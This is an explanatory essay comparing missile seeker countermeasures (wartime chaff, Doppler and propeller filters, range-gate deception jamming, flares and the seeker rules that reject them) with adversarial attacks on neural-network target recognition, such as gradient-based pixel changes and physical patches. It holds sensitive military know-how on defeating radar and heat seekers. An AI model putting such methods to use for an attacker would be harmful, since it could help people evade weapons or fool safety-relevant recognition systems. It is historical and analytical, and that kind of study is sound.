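# Missile seeker deception as a precedent for attacks on machine-learning target recognition

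## How a missile seeker and a trained classifier tell a target from a decoy

Missile seeker deception makes a guided missile steer towards the wrong object or towards nothing. A seeker is the sensor and processing in a missile's nose that find the target and guide the missile towards it, usually by radar or by the target's heat. Actions the target's side takes to cause an error are called countermeasures. They go back to 1943, when British bombers over Hamburg dropped chaff (clouds of metal strips that return radar echoes) to swamp German ground radar. Flares against heat-seeking missiles came later. Missile designers responded with rejection rules, which military writers also call counter-countermeasures. These are hand-built tests that a seeker uses to discard signals that don't behave like a target's.

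A similar contest has begun over software. Automatic target recognition, the software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data, increasingly uses neural networks, which engineers train on example images instead of programming with explicit rules. Researchers have deceived such networks with stickers, paint and patterned spectacle frames. Militaries have some eighty years of experience in deceiving hand-built equipment but little more than ten in deceiving trained networks. The older experience applies to the newer problem only to the extent that both kinds of machine fail for the same reasons, which depends first on how each one distinguishes targets from everything else.

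### What a seeker measures

*Homing Missile Guidance and Control*, from Johns Hopkins APL, defines a homing missile as one that guides itself, with an onboard sensor supplying the data for each steering decision. *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures* (White, 2012), a US Navy teaching text, uses a sailors' rule to explain how such a missile intercepts an aircraft. If another ship stays on a constant bearing while the distance shrinks, the two ships will collide.

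Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance*, derive the steering law that follows from it, proportional navigation. Call the straight line from missile to target the line of sight. If that line does not rotate and the gap keeps closing, the missile will hit. The law therefore commands a sideways acceleration

a = N · V · λ̇

where λ̇ is the rate at which the line of sight rotates, V is the closing speed and N is a constant, and the missile keeps turning until the rotation has gone. No term in the equation describes what the object is. The law steers towards a flare exactly as well as towards an aircraft, so any protection against deception has to sit upstream, in the sensor and the processing that pick out a direction to follow.

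The information available for that processing depends on the type of seeker. An active radar seeker transmits its own beam, a semi-active seeker receives echoes of a beam that another radar holds on the target, and an infrared seeker transmits nothing and detects the target's heat. Palumbo and colleagues list a seeker's jobs as tracking the target continuously, measuring the angle or rotation rate of the line of sight, isolating itself from the pitching and yawing of the missile body, and measuring closing speed if possible. Radar can measure closing speed through the Doppler shift, the change in frequency of an echo from a moving object, and Palumbo (2010) notes that semi-active seekers can supply it too, depending on their design. Measuring it with infrared is difficult. Closing speed matters for steering, and it also gives a designer another property in which a decoy may differ from a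 real target.

The early heat seekers that White describes use a simple rule to reject sunlit clouds, which are often brighter than the aircraft. A telescope focuses the scene onto a spinning disc with clear and opaque segments, and a single detector sits behind the disc. Light from the aircraft flickers as the segments pass, and the timing of the flicker gives the aircraft's direction. Designers made the segments narrow so that each one either blocks or passes the small image of a distant aircraft, which makes its signal flicker fully. A cloud spreads over several segments at once and flickers weakly, and an electronic filter suppresses most of the remaining cloud signal. The rule relies on distant aircraft looking small and clouds looking large. It works on clouds because they are not designed to evade it, but it does not reject a flare, which is small and bright.

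### Two errors and one threshold

A missile seeker or trained classifier decides whether an object is a target or something else. It can make two kinds of error: a missed target, when it rejects or overlooks a real target, and a false acceptance, when it takes a decoy or any other object for the target.

Missile defence offers a clear mathematical treatment of the problem, because a defender must pick out warheads from everything flying with them. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, called this task discrimination. Aftergood (2016), in *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)*, quotes its definition, which covers incidental debris as well as deliberate decoys. Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, reduce the task to one measured quantity and one threshold, and call the two errors leakage and false alarm.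 Wilkening takes the same approach in his own model, in which warheads and decoys partly overlap in some signature, such as infrared brightness or radar echo.

Poor sensors cause only part of the overlap. Weiner and Rocklin point out that a defender cannot weigh an object in flight and must estimate its mass from its motion, which is only loosely related to mass. Even a sensor with no measurement error would give a spread of values for each kind of object, so better instruments can narrow the curves only to that spread.

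Suppose a measured feature x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 2 for targets and 0 for decoys. The system accepts every object with x above a threshold of 1. It therefore misses the 15.9% of targets that lie more than one standard deviation below their mean, and accepts the 15.9% of decoys that lie more than one standard deviation above theirs.

If the adversary builds a better decoy, with a mean of 1, the sensor is unchanged and the missed-target rate stays at 15.9%. But false acceptance rises to 50%, because the threshold is now at the middle of the decoy curve. The defender can bring false acceptance back to 15.9% by raising the threshold to 2, but the system then misses half of all targets, because the threshold is at the middle of the target curve. A threshold of 1.5 gives 30.9% of each error. The last column of the table is for an attack with one target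 and ten decoys, a mixture that Weiner and Rocklin use in several examples, and a defender who fires one interceptor at each accepted object.

| Decoy mean | Threshold | Missed targets | False acceptances | Average number of shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 50% | 5.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 15.9% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 3.8 |

Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. How severe this tradeoff is depends on the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation, which Weiner and Rocklin call the k factor. The better decoy cut k from 2 to 1, and the defender can recover the lost separation by adding a second measurement but not by moving the threshold. If the errors of the two measurements are independent, their combined separation is given by k² = k₁² + k₂², so a defender left with k₁ = 1 needs a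 second feature with k₂ of about 1.7 to get back to 2. The model is a simplification, since a mixture of decoy types can give a curve with several peaks, but it shows why designers look for new features to measure once an opponent has matched the old ones.

The right threshold depends on the consequences of each error. For Weiner and Rocklin, a false acceptance wastes an interceptor, while a missed warhead gets through, which is usually far worse. A missile fired at an aircraft can make both errors at once, because it can fly to only one place. According to White, most infrared missiles cannot search for the target again after launch, so once a decoy has drawn the seeker's field of view off the aircraft, the missile will miss.

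### How a neural network learns its boundary

In a hand-built system, a person chooses the feature and sets the threshold. Silberman describes this process for infrared discrimination in US Navy missile defence. Engineers generate a range of signatures for each class of object, extract features from them, model how each feature varies within each class, draw decision boundaries, and calculate the probability of error. They repeat the later steps with new features until the expected errors are low enough.

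Training replaces most of this. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes the usual method, supervised learning. Engineers give a training algorithm labelled examples, and the algorithm adjusts the model to minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are.

The worked example is small enough to train by hand. Let the model turn the measurement x into a probability that the object is a target,

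p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wx + b))

with two adjustable numbers, a weight w and an offset b. Let the loss be −ln p when the label reads "target" and −ln(1 − p) when it reads "decoy", so that a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the adjustable numbers would have to move to raise it fastest, and training takes small steps the opposite way. For this model the gradient is (p − y)x for w and (p − y) for b, where y is 1 for a target and 0 for a decoy.

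Training starts with w and b at zero, so p is 0.5 for every object. A target that measures 2 gives a gradient of (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1 for w, so the algorithm increases w slightly. A decoy that measures 0 leaves w unchanged and lowers b slightly. After many examples, with equal numbers of targets and decoys, w settles near 2 and b near −2. The probability is then one half at x = 1, which is the same threshold as in the worked example, but here the algorithm has learned it from the examples.

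An image network stacks many such units in layers. It takes thousands of pixel values instead of one measurement, and it may have millions of weights, each with its own gradient. The early layers learn whatever combinations of pixels help to lower the loss, so no engineer picks the features. The boundary between two classes becomes a surface in a space with one dimension per pixel. Training moves that surface toward the right place around the training examples but does not directly constrain it in the rest of the space.

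### Adversarial examples, transfer and access

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a trained model misjudges it. Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, whereas the attacker commonly holds the weights fixed, calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The change can be too slight for a person to notice. NIST credits the groups of Szegedy and Biggio with finding the method independently in 2013.

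Slight changes can be enough because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a colour image 32 pixels square, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If each value shifts by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by about 3.1. By the probability formula above, that reduces a confidence of 95% to about 50%. If the same shifts go in random directions, most of them cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.06. Real networks are not weighted sums, but close to any given image a weighted sum built from the gradient approximates them, often well enough for the attack to work.

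Changing pixels one by one requires access to the image file. In the RAND Corporation study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues consider this unlikely in war, since an enemy who had already broken into the network that carries the images could do worse things there. They assume that the attacker has to change the object in front of the sensor. An adversarial example made this way, such as a printed patch, is called a physical attack, and it must still fool the classifier when seen through a camera or radar. NIST lists the difficulties, which include changes in distance, angle and lighting and the limits of the camera itself, so a pattern that works in one photograph may fail in another.

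Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can calculate its gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can submit inputs and see the model's outputs. Others have to build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the real one. An attack that does is said to transfer.

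Zhang and colleagues ran a small test of how much an attacker's knowledge of a model matters. They trained a simple network to sort everyday images into ten classes, which it did with 73% accuracy, and then attacked it with a basic gradient method. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had to collect separate training data and guessed the network's structure wrongly cut it to 18%. Blurring that attacker's training images, to imitate a rival with a different sensor, raised accuracy under attack only to 20%.

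Keeping the model secret gave the defender very little protection here. But the network was weak, the attacker altered image files rather than physical objects, and the researchers warn that results vary from case to case. Overall, they judged that attacks meant to hide military objects pose less risk than the academic literature implies, partly because an attacker needs to know so much and partly because simpler ways of hiding are often cheaper and more effective.

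### Masking, decoys and disguise

Countermeasures can act on the decoy, the target or the signal that reaches the sensor, and each approach has a counterpart in image recognition.

A decoy is a separate object or signal meant to be taken for the target. The worked example represents this by shifting the decoy mean from 0 to 1. A flare, the standard decoy against a heat seeker, leaves the aircraft, outshines it in the wavelengths that the seeker receives, and draws the track away as it falls behind. For image recognition, Zhang and colleagues cite a plastic turtle that other researchers 3D-printed with a special surface pattern and that a vision program classified as a rifle. The turtle wasn't made to protect a rifle, but a system searching for rifles would falsely accept it, and someone could set out many copies as decoys.

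Disguise, which Weiner and Rocklin call antisimulation, changes the target's own appearance so that the system misses it or mistakes it for something else. This shifts the target curve towards the decoys. Aircraft designers do this by reducing the heat an aircraft shows against the sky. White treats such suppression as the first element of defence because it shrinks the area from which a missile can lock on, but he adds that it can rarely prevent lock-on altogether. In image recognition, NIST describes printed spectacle frames that made a face-recognition system miss the wearer or identify them as someone else.

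Masking hides the target's signal under a stronger one. An infrared jammer is a pulsing heat source that stays on the aircraft. If it is bright enough, its signal overrides that of the engines and the seeker cannot hold a steady track. If it is too weak, it makes the aircraft easier to detect from further away. White's example also partly resembles a decoy, because designers time the pulses so that the seeker's circuits register a target in the wrong direction. The image-recognition version is a conspicuous sticker in the same picture as the object. The object remains in plain view, but the sticker affects the network's score so strongly that the object's own features hardly count.

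Zhang and colleagues associate hiding with missed targets and decoys with false acceptances, and they describe how false acceptances can lead to missed targets. In their scenario, human analysts check every detection that the software reports. Enough decoys would overwhelm the analysts, who would at some point have to ignore the system, including its real detections.

### Opponents who adapt

Weather and electronic noise cause the same two errors as decoys, but engineers handle them well. Weiner and Rocklin note that a radar searching for an echo in noise often achieves a false-alarm probability of one in a hundred million or lower, because engineers know the statistics of noise and can raise the threshold until the rate is low enough. They do not hope for a rate that low with decoys, because the link between an object's physical properties and what the sensor records is less well understood,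 there are many kinds of targets and decoys, and the attacker is deliberately trying to make the two look alike to the sensor.

An adaptive adversary is an opponent who changes the deception after learning how the defence works. Fog may cause large errors in every measurement a sensor makes, but the fog does not depend on where the designer put the threshold, so the designer can test the sensor on a foggy day and rely on the result next year. In the worked example, the decoy mean moved to 1 because the threshold was there. Deliberate choice also mattered in the pixel calculation, where shifts of equal size moved the score about fifty times as far when somebody had chosen their directions.

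Weiner and Rocklin build the opponent into their mathematics through the order of moves. The defence first deploys I interceptors and sensors with a given k factor. The offence then picks the numbers of warheads M and decoys N that do the most damage, and only during the attack does the defence set its threshold τ. The probability that one or more warheads get through is then

L(I, k) = max over M, N of [ min over τ of L(M, N, I, k, τ) ]

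In this set-up, the offence knows the number of interceptors and may know k, but does not know the threshold. A white-box attacker on a trained classifier also has the threshold, because the weights determine the decision boundary.

Every decoy takes up room that a warhead could have used, and heavy decoys that match a warhead closely take up more room than light ones that match it badly. In one example, the attacker has ten warheads and can swap each for ten decoys, while the defence has k = 3 and eight interceptors. The most damaging attack in that case uses no decoys.

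According to White, anyone who understands how a particular missile works can always design a decoy that defeats it. Missile designers can in time make the missile reject that decoy, and he regards the time and money each response takes as the critical quantities. In practice, the aircraft's side is limited because it does not know which missile is approaching. Many different missiles are in service, an infrared missile transmits nothing that would identify it, and no system fielded when White wrote could identify the type of an approaching missile. This is one reason aircraft release a mixture of decoys with different characteristics instead of the one best suited to the missile.

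## Chaff and deceptive jamming against radar since Hamburg in 1943

British bomber crews in 1943 had an easier problem than the aircrews in White's account, because their intelligence officers knew which radars Germany used. The gun-aiming radars and the night-fighter radars worked in the same frequency band, so one kind of decoy could deceive both.

The decoy was a strip of metallised paper. A strip about half as long as the radar's wavelength resonates in the beam and returns a much larger echo than its size would suggest. A bundle of strips thrown from an aircraft spreads into a cloud that can look like another aircraft on a radar screen, and many clouds together hide the real aircraft among them. The Association of Old Crows' *Spoofing, Jamming, Chaff, and Flares* traces British research on the idea to the mid-1930s. The British called the strips Window, the Germans called them Düppel,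 and the Americans called them chaff, the name still used today.

### Why Britain and Germany held chaff back

Each side feared that the other would copy the idea. According to notes from CIOS, an Allied committee that collected German technical secrets at the end of the war, German engineers began work on Düppel in 1940. Their superiors soon banned the work, and even discussion of it, so that Britain would not learn of the idea.

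The British Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942. They withdrew permission when Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that the strips would also blind the radar in British night fighters. By October an intelligence report called it certain that the Germans understood the principle, so secrecy was no longer a reason to hold Window back, but the fear of retaliation remained. In April 1943 planners found that the factories had made too little Window and cut it to the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff then decided to wait until Allied troops had landed in Sicily.

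Between 1 April and 14 July 1943 Britain lost 858 bombers and Germany lost about 27. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, estimated that Window might have saved 230 of the British bombers and 16 of the German ones. Churchill approved its use on 15 July and took personal responsibility for the decision.

According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, General Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, said after the war that Britain had chosen exactly the right moment to use Window. Earlier in the war, the German electronics industry could probably have built large numbers of radars immune to it, but by July 1943 the industry had almost no spare capacity.

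A dated list from a German wartime paper, reproduced in *Düppel considerations*, makes his claim harder to accept in full. On 29 October 1942 the German air ministry called for immediate countermeasures, and in January 1943 the test centre at Werneuchen recommended looking into a filter based on motion. Six months later the gun radars around Hamburg still had no working protection. An industry under actual attack might have moved faster, so the list doesn't settle what would have happened in 1942.

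### Hamburg and the bomber loss rates

On the night of 24 July 1943 Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg, and each crew threw out a bundle of chaff strips, code-named Window, every minute on the way in and out. The strips deceived the human operators who classified echoes on the screens of ground and night-fighter radars. No missile seekers were involved, because Germany had no radar-guided anti-aircraft missile in service. Searchlights wandered, guns fired more or less at random and the fighters could not find the bombers. The week of attacks that followed killed more than 40,000 civilians in the city.

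*103 Squadron RAF*, a squadron history, puts the first night's losses at 12 aircraft, or 1.5% of the force. The table compares that with losses in the raids before and after.

| Raids in 1943 | Aircraft sent | Missing | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 major raids of the Ruhr campaign, March to July | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24 July (first use of Window) | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Essen, 25 July | 705 | 26 | 3.7% |
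| Berlin, 31 August | 622 | 47 | 7.6% |
| 33 major raids on Germany, 24 July to mid-November | 17,021 | 695 | 4.1% |

Losses had been rising before Hamburg, and *The Bomber War*, part of the Canadian official history, gives a loss rate of 5.4% for major raids in June. At that rate, the attackers would have lost about 43 aircraft in the first Hamburg raid instead of 12.

The gain over the following four months was much smaller. Planners had expected Window to save about a third of the bombers that Germany was shooting down, but the average loss rate fell by only about an eighth, from 4.7% to 4.1%. The comparison is rough because the raids also changed. Fewer of the later targets had gun defences as heavy as the Ruhr's, which would have lowered losses even without Window, but many of the later flights went deeper into Germany, which gave the fighters more time to shoot bombers down. The fast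 Mosquito bombers serve as a crude control because they flew too widely spread out to get cover from Window, and their losses rose over the same period.

### Filters for motion and for propellers

German engineers first tried to distinguish aircraft from paper strips by their motion. The strips lose their forward speed soon after release and then drift with the wind, while the bomber keeps flying forward.

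A radar can tell a moving object from a stationary one by the phase of the echo, the point in its cycle at which the returning wave arrives. Phase depends on distance, so a stationary object returns every pulse with the same phase, while the phase of an approaching object's echo shifts steadily from pulse to pulse. The standard gun-laying radar, the Würzburg, could not use this because its successive pulses did not start in step. The Würzlaus filter added a small oscillator that locked the transmitter and kept the pulses in step, so that an operator could distinguish a moving echo from a nearly stationary one.

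The steady change of phase amounts to a change of frequency, the Doppler shift, which for a radar is

f = 2v / λ

where v is the speed at which the object approaches and λ is the wavelength. *Düppel considerations* gives the Würzburg's wavelength as 53.6 centimetres. A bomber flying straight at the radar at 100 metres per second therefore shifts the echo by about 373 cycles per second. Strips blown towards the radar by a wind of 15 metres per second shift it by about 56. The two are easy to separate.

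But v is only the speed along the line to the radar. A bomber heading 80 degrees away from that line approaches at only 17 metres per second, which gives a shift of 65 hertz, close to the chaff's 56. A bomber flying exactly across the line gives no shift at all. A filter that rejects everything moving along the line more slowly than the wind therefore also rejects any bomber within about nine degrees of crossing at right angles. Widening the rejected band removes more chaff but also more aircraft, so it trades false acceptances for missed targets, as in the worked example with one threshold. CIOS also lists Windlaus ("wind louse") with Würzlaus among the main measures in use, and its name suggests a correction for drifting strips.

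Nürnberg, the other main filter, let the operator listen to a chosen echo for the sound of propellers. Turning blades make the strength of an aircraft's echo rise and fall rapidly, and Nürnberg turned that variation into sound. Paper strips make no such sound, however fast the wind carries them. The test also works on an aircraft flying across the beam, where Würzlaus is weakest.

Engineers demonstrated Würzlaus at Werneuchen on 10 August 1943, 17 days after Hamburg, and an improved version together with Nürnberg on 11 September. They were this quick because they had started work before the attack. Delivering the filters to the guns and making them useful took much longer. *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, a set of articles from an American wartime magazine with notes by the historian Arthur Bauer, reports that every one of these devices shortened the radar's range. The Allies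 at first thought this loss was serious enough to make the filters ineffective. Prisoners captured in Normandy in 1944 said the filters were effective, and nearly all the newest small Würzburgs around Cherbourg carried some or all of the modifications. Prisoners' opinions are weak evidence of how many bombers the filters helped shoot down, but the German army is unlikely to have fitted them so widely if they had only made its radars worse.

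### New frequencies and new tactics

A chaff strip works best near the wavelength it was cut for, so the Germans also responded by moving their radars to a wider range of frequencies. Würzburg radars had once operated within a band 10 megahertz wide, but by 1944 they were spread over more than 100 megahertz.

This meant the Allies needed more resources for jamming as well as for chaff. American bombers carried a transmitter called Carpet that hid Würzburg echoes in noise, and crews had tuned each set before take-off so that the sets in a formation together covered the whole band. Once the band widened, two transmitters in every aircraft were no longer enough. The Americans therefore put a search receiver, three transmitters and a specially trained operator in selected aircraft. The operator found the strongest radar signals, tuned a transmitter to each and retuned it if the radar changed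 frequency.

One American bomb group lost 2.55% of its sorties to anti-aircraft fire in a month when it used chaff and pre-tuned jammers. The next month, when operators tuned the jammers in flight, it lost 0.4%. Bauer doubts the comparison because the German position was collapsing at the time, and two months of data from one group would be weak evidence in any case.

German night fighters also changed radar frequency. *The Bomber War* describes how a Wellington crew flew as bait in December 1942 to record the signals of the fighters' radar, Lichtenstein, and radioed the details home while a fighter was shooting at them. Lichtenstein used the same frequency range as the Würzburg, so one size of strip was enough over Hamburg. Over the following winter, German squadrons received a new Lichtenstein with a much longer wavelength, and the existing strips did little against it. The new radar kept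 this advantage until July 1944, when a German crew landed in England by mistake with one on board and the British cut longer strips to match.

The fastest reply, a tactic known as Wild Boar, needed no new radar. Pilots of single-engined fighters looked for bombers by eye against the light of searchlights and fires. They had begun trying this three weeks before Hamburg, so it was ready when the radars failed. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, from the same official history, quotes a German radar operator whose crew used the method over Berlin in August. He said radar had nothing to do with their success that night. On 31 August other German aircraft dropped flares above the bombers to light them up for fighters without radar.

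The Berlin raid of 31 August lost 7.6% of its bombers, and the third Berlin raid, on 3 September, lost 6.3%. Two raids on the city in March, before Window, had lost about 2.3% and 6.4%. Berlin was a long flight, and a third of the aircraft lost on 31 August were Stirlings, an older type that the British kept out of the next attack. Still, within six weeks of Hamburg, Window was no longer keeping losses over Berlin below their earlier level. Window interfered with radar, but Wild Boar pilots looked for bombers silhouetted against the burning city and did not need radar to find them. Wild Boar depended on clear nights and light from below, and the Luftwaffe gave it up in 1944 as losses mounted and the weather worsened.

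### Paying to imitate motion

To beat a test based on motion, a deceiver has to make the false target move. In the most elaborate wartime example, the British scientist Robert Cockburn simulated two invasion fleets with falling foil on the eve of the Normandy landings, to deceive radar operators watching the coast of France (Price, 1985, *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*).

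Six to eight bombers in two lines flew long, narrow circuits while dropping foil. Each circuit took seven minutes, and the pattern moved forward a mile after each one, so the radar echo advanced at about eight knots, a believable speed for ships. Small boats underneath towed balloons with radar reflectors inside. Researchers now use similar reflectors against radar-image classifiers. Other aircraft jammed the radars only lightly, so that the operators could still see the false fleet.

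Cockburn first tried the method on captured German radars in Scotland, where it worked, but the operators knew what they were looking at. He then tried it on a British radar station in Yorkshire without warning the crew, who reported the largest convoy they had ever seen.

Concealment over Hamburg had required some foil-backed paper and one crew member's time on each bomber. Simulating one slow fleet for a few hours took a squadron of heavy bombers flying to a timetable, because the foil could not move like a fleet on its own. Imitating a formation of aircraft this way would have been even harder.

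### Chaff against radar-guided missiles

Radar-guided missiles use the same kind of sensor, so chaff can deceive them too. Engineers can build the motion test into the seeker, where it runs without an operator. Aircraft today usually launch chaff to break a track that a missile already holds.

Chaff slows to the speed of the wind soon after release, so a missile closes on it, as on the ground ahead, at roughly the missile's own speed. The seeker therefore discards echoes in a narrow band around that closing speed. An aircraft flying towards the missile closes faster than this and one flying away closes more slowly, so the filter passes their echoes.

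The aircraft can hide from the seeker by turning to fly across the line to the missile. Its closing speed then matches that of the ground and the chaff, so its echo falls in the band of Doppler shifts that the seeker filters out. Pilots call this notching. The filter creates this blind spot, and anyone who understands the filter can work out where it lies. The maneuver is hard to sustain because the pilot has to hold a particular heading relative to a fast-moving missile. Against a modern radar it probably works only for a moment, since any change in geometry brings the Doppler shift back.

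An aircraft can also get chaff past the filter by giving it a false Doppler shift. It points a jammer at the cloud and transmits at a frequency that makes the reflected signal look like the echo of something moving at aircraft speed, so the radar can't reject the chaff by Doppler alone. The strips are still cheap, but the aircraft now needs a transmitter, knowledge of the radar's frequency and a good estimate of the shift that will pass the filter.

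Plain chaff works better for ships than for aircraft because a ship's speed is much closer to that of the drifting strips. A warship at thirty knots moves at about 15 metres per second, no faster than a strong wind, so a Doppler filter that rejects chaff may reject the ship as well. British warships used chaff heavily in the Falklands War of 1982.

### How a jammer captures a tracking gate

Deceptive jamming returns a false version of the radar's own signal, whereas noise jamming hides the echo. The Association of Old Crows describes an early British device called Moonshine that amplified a radar's echo so that one aircraft looked like a formation of bombers. Jammers made to break a tracking radar's lock similarly deceive the circuit that follows the target.

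A tracking radar measures distance by timing the echo. To exclude other signals, it accepts only those that arrive in a short interval, called the range gate, around the moment when the echo should arrive. A common design compares the energy in the early and late halves of the gate, then moves the gate until the two are equal. This keeps the gate on a moving target, but the circuit follows whatever signal dominates the gate.

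The jammer on the aircraft receives each pulse and sends back a copy that is stronger than the real echo and at first nearly simultaneous with it, so the gate settles on the copy. The jammer then waits slightly longer before each reply. The false target seems to fall back, and the gate follows it until the real echo lies outside. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, but the signal has to go out and back, so each extra millionth of a second of delay adds 150 metres to the apparent distance. When the jammer stops, the gate is empty and the radar has to search again. The same method works on a radar that tracks by Doppler shift, except that the jammer gradually changes the frequency of its replies instead of their delay.

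Designers responded by making radars check whether their measurements agree. Suppose an aircraft is closing at 300 metres per second and the jammer steadily lengthens the delay on its copy of the radar pulse, so that the apparent distance shrinks by only 200 metres each second. A simple copy keeps the true Doppler shift, which corresponds to 300 metres per second. A radar that measures both distance and Doppler shift can detect the mismatch and reject the track. To avoid this, the jammer has to change delay and frequency together. Modern jammers that store the radar pulse digitally can do this, though they are far more complicated than a simple repeater.

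A second check is whether the target's acceleration is plausible. A false target that slowed from 300 to 200 metres per second within one second would be decelerating at about ten times the acceleration due to gravity, more than a fighter can normally manage. The jammer must therefore lead the gate away slowly, while the missile keeps getting closer.

Capturing the seeker's range tracking may not save the aircraft. The jammer's copy of the radar pulse comes from the aircraft itself, so its direction is correct, and proportional navigation does not use distance. A seeker that has lost the range can keep steering towards the jammer's strong signal. The aircraft therefore usually needs a second deception that acts on direction, such as chaff or a separate decoy to which the track can transfer.

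Timing is the hardest feature of a real echo to imitate. A jammer cannot copy a pulse it has not yet received, and its circuits add some delay, so the front edge of the real echo reaches the radar first. A seeker that tracks the front edge can largely ignore the copy behind it. If the radar sends pulses at regular intervals, the jammer can predict the next one and reply early, so designers vary the intervals unpredictably. The remaining option is to fly a jammer closer to the radar than the target aircraft, on another aircraft or an expendable decoy.

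## Flares and the rules heat-seeking missiles use to reject them

A heat-seeking missile can use few of the checks that protect a radar. It transmits no pulse, so it has no front edge to track and no Doppler shift to compare with distance. Its designers can use only the incoming heat's brightness, rate of change in brightness, wavelengths, direction and, in newer missiles, shape. Designers have based a rejection rule on each of these properties, and each rule has led to a new kind of flare.

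### Why the first seekers followed flares

The US Navy developed the first heat-seeking anti-aircraft missile, Sidewinder, in the late 1940s, and Taiwanese pilots first fired it in combat in 1958. Its spinning-disc seeker could indicate only one direction at a time, so when two hot objects were in view, the missile steered towards a point between them, closer to the brighter one.

If a flare is four times as bright as the aircraft, the average of their positions, weighted by brightness, lies four-fifths of the way from the aircraft to the flare. The seeker turns to keep this point in the centre of its view, so as the flare falls behind, the aircraft drifts towards the edge. The seeker responds less strongly to sources near the edge, so the aircraft affects its aim less and less until the seeker follows only the flare.

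According to White, a flare must reach the required brightness while it is still close to the aircraft and burn until the aircraft is out of the seeker's view. It can't move away from the aircraft faster than the seeker can turn, or it will leave the seeker's view before the missile responds. It must also fit in a dispenser tube. An object that small can outshine a jet engine only by being much hotter, so a flare differs from an aircraft in temperature as well as in motion.

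Flares are very effective against seekers that ignore these differences. In a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University, *Pre-emptive Infrared Countermeasures*, Jackman (2011) simulated shoulder-launched missiles fired at a fast jet and at a four-engined transport. Each set of runs covered 240 engagements, from 24 directions and 10 distances. When the aircraft released flares in response to a missile with no rejection rules, it escaped every time.

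### A sudden rise in brightness

A flare has to light quickly, because a slow one would leave the seeker's view before it outshone the aircraft. An aircraft's heat normally changes gradually. A seeker can therefore measure how fast the incoming signal grows and treat a jump as a sign of a flare.

The jump in brightness indicates that a flare has probably appeared, but not which source in view is the flare. White therefore considers the rule too weak to use alone and describes it as a trigger for another rule. Jackman compared it with a different trigger, a sudden change in how fast the seeker head has to turn, and found that brightness worked better because it changed more clearly when the flare was released.

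Lighting the afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust, can also cause a jump in brightness, and so perhaps can sunlight flashing off a canopy. A false trigger does little harm if the seeker responds only by looking for a second source, but if it stops tracking, it may lose a real target.

Flare designers responded with flares that brighten slowly. A slow flare still has to outshine the aircraft before the two are far apart, so White rates it as useful against some missiles, mainly at longer range, when used with other decoys.

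### Separation from the aircraft

A flare has no engine, so air resistance slows it sharply after release. When the missile sees the aircraft from the side, the flare drops behind, and the line of sight to it starts to rotate differently from the line of sight to the aircraft. The seeker already measures this rotation because proportional navigation steers by it.

Jackman describes two ways to use the difference. In one, the seeker briefly stops tracking and the missile keeps turning at the same rate. In the other, the seeker stops tracking and swings its view ahead in the direction the target was moving. When tracking resumes, the flare should have dropped out of the back of the view and the aircraft should still be in it. Both methods rely on the aircraft continuing to move as before, not on identifying which source is the flare, so a pilot who turns hard during the pause may escape without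 further help from the flare.

The seeker can lose even an aircraft that flies straight. It has no information about how fast the target is crossing its view, so the size of the forward swing has to be a compromise. If the swing is too small, the flare stays in view, and if it is too large, the aircraft leaves the view as well. Jackman could not find a setting that suited every direction of approach. When the missile chases from directly behind or meets the aircraft head-on, the flare and the aircraft separate little sideways, and the rule hardly helps.

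Adding the forward swing to a more advanced seeker still cut the simulated jet's escape rate from 100% to 47%. The transport escaped in 48% or 61% of engagements, depending on where on the aircraft it released its flares.

Flare designers responded to this rule by making flares that keep up with the aircraft. Some have an aerodynamic shape so that they slow down less, and others carry a small rocket motor. As with Cockburn's false invasion fleet, imitating motion took more equipment than imitating a strong signal.

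### A narrow field of view

A heat-seeking missile's narrow field of view excludes heat from the wrong direction, much as a tracking radar's range gate excludes echoes that arrive at the wrong time. The narrow view relies on the assumption that the aircraft is still close to where it was a moment ago.

Early seekers viewed their whole field of view continuously. The conical-scan seekers that followed swing a slightly offset view in a circle, so a source well off centre is out of view for part of each turn. Later designs sweep a much smaller view across the scene. The sweep often traces a rosette, a pattern of petals that cross at the centre, so the detector samples the middle of the scene far more often than the edges. Engineers call this pseudo-imaging because software can build a crude picture from the samples and separate an aircraft and a flare into two sources.

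A seeker's field of view covers less width as the missile nears the aircraft. A one-degree field of view is about 53 metres wide at a distance of 10,000 feet and about 11 metres wide at 2,000 feet. A flare 30 metres behind the aircraft can therefore be in view with it at the longer distance but not at the shorter one. White gives such changes in geometry as one reason for carrying varied decoys, since a decoy that fails at 10,000 feet may save the aircraft at 2,000.

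A narrow field of view does not help the seeker distinguish a flare from an aircraft when both are inside it. If the seeker tracks the flare even briefly, the aircraft leaves a narrow view sooner than a wide one, and the seeker then continues to follow the flare with the aircraft out of view.

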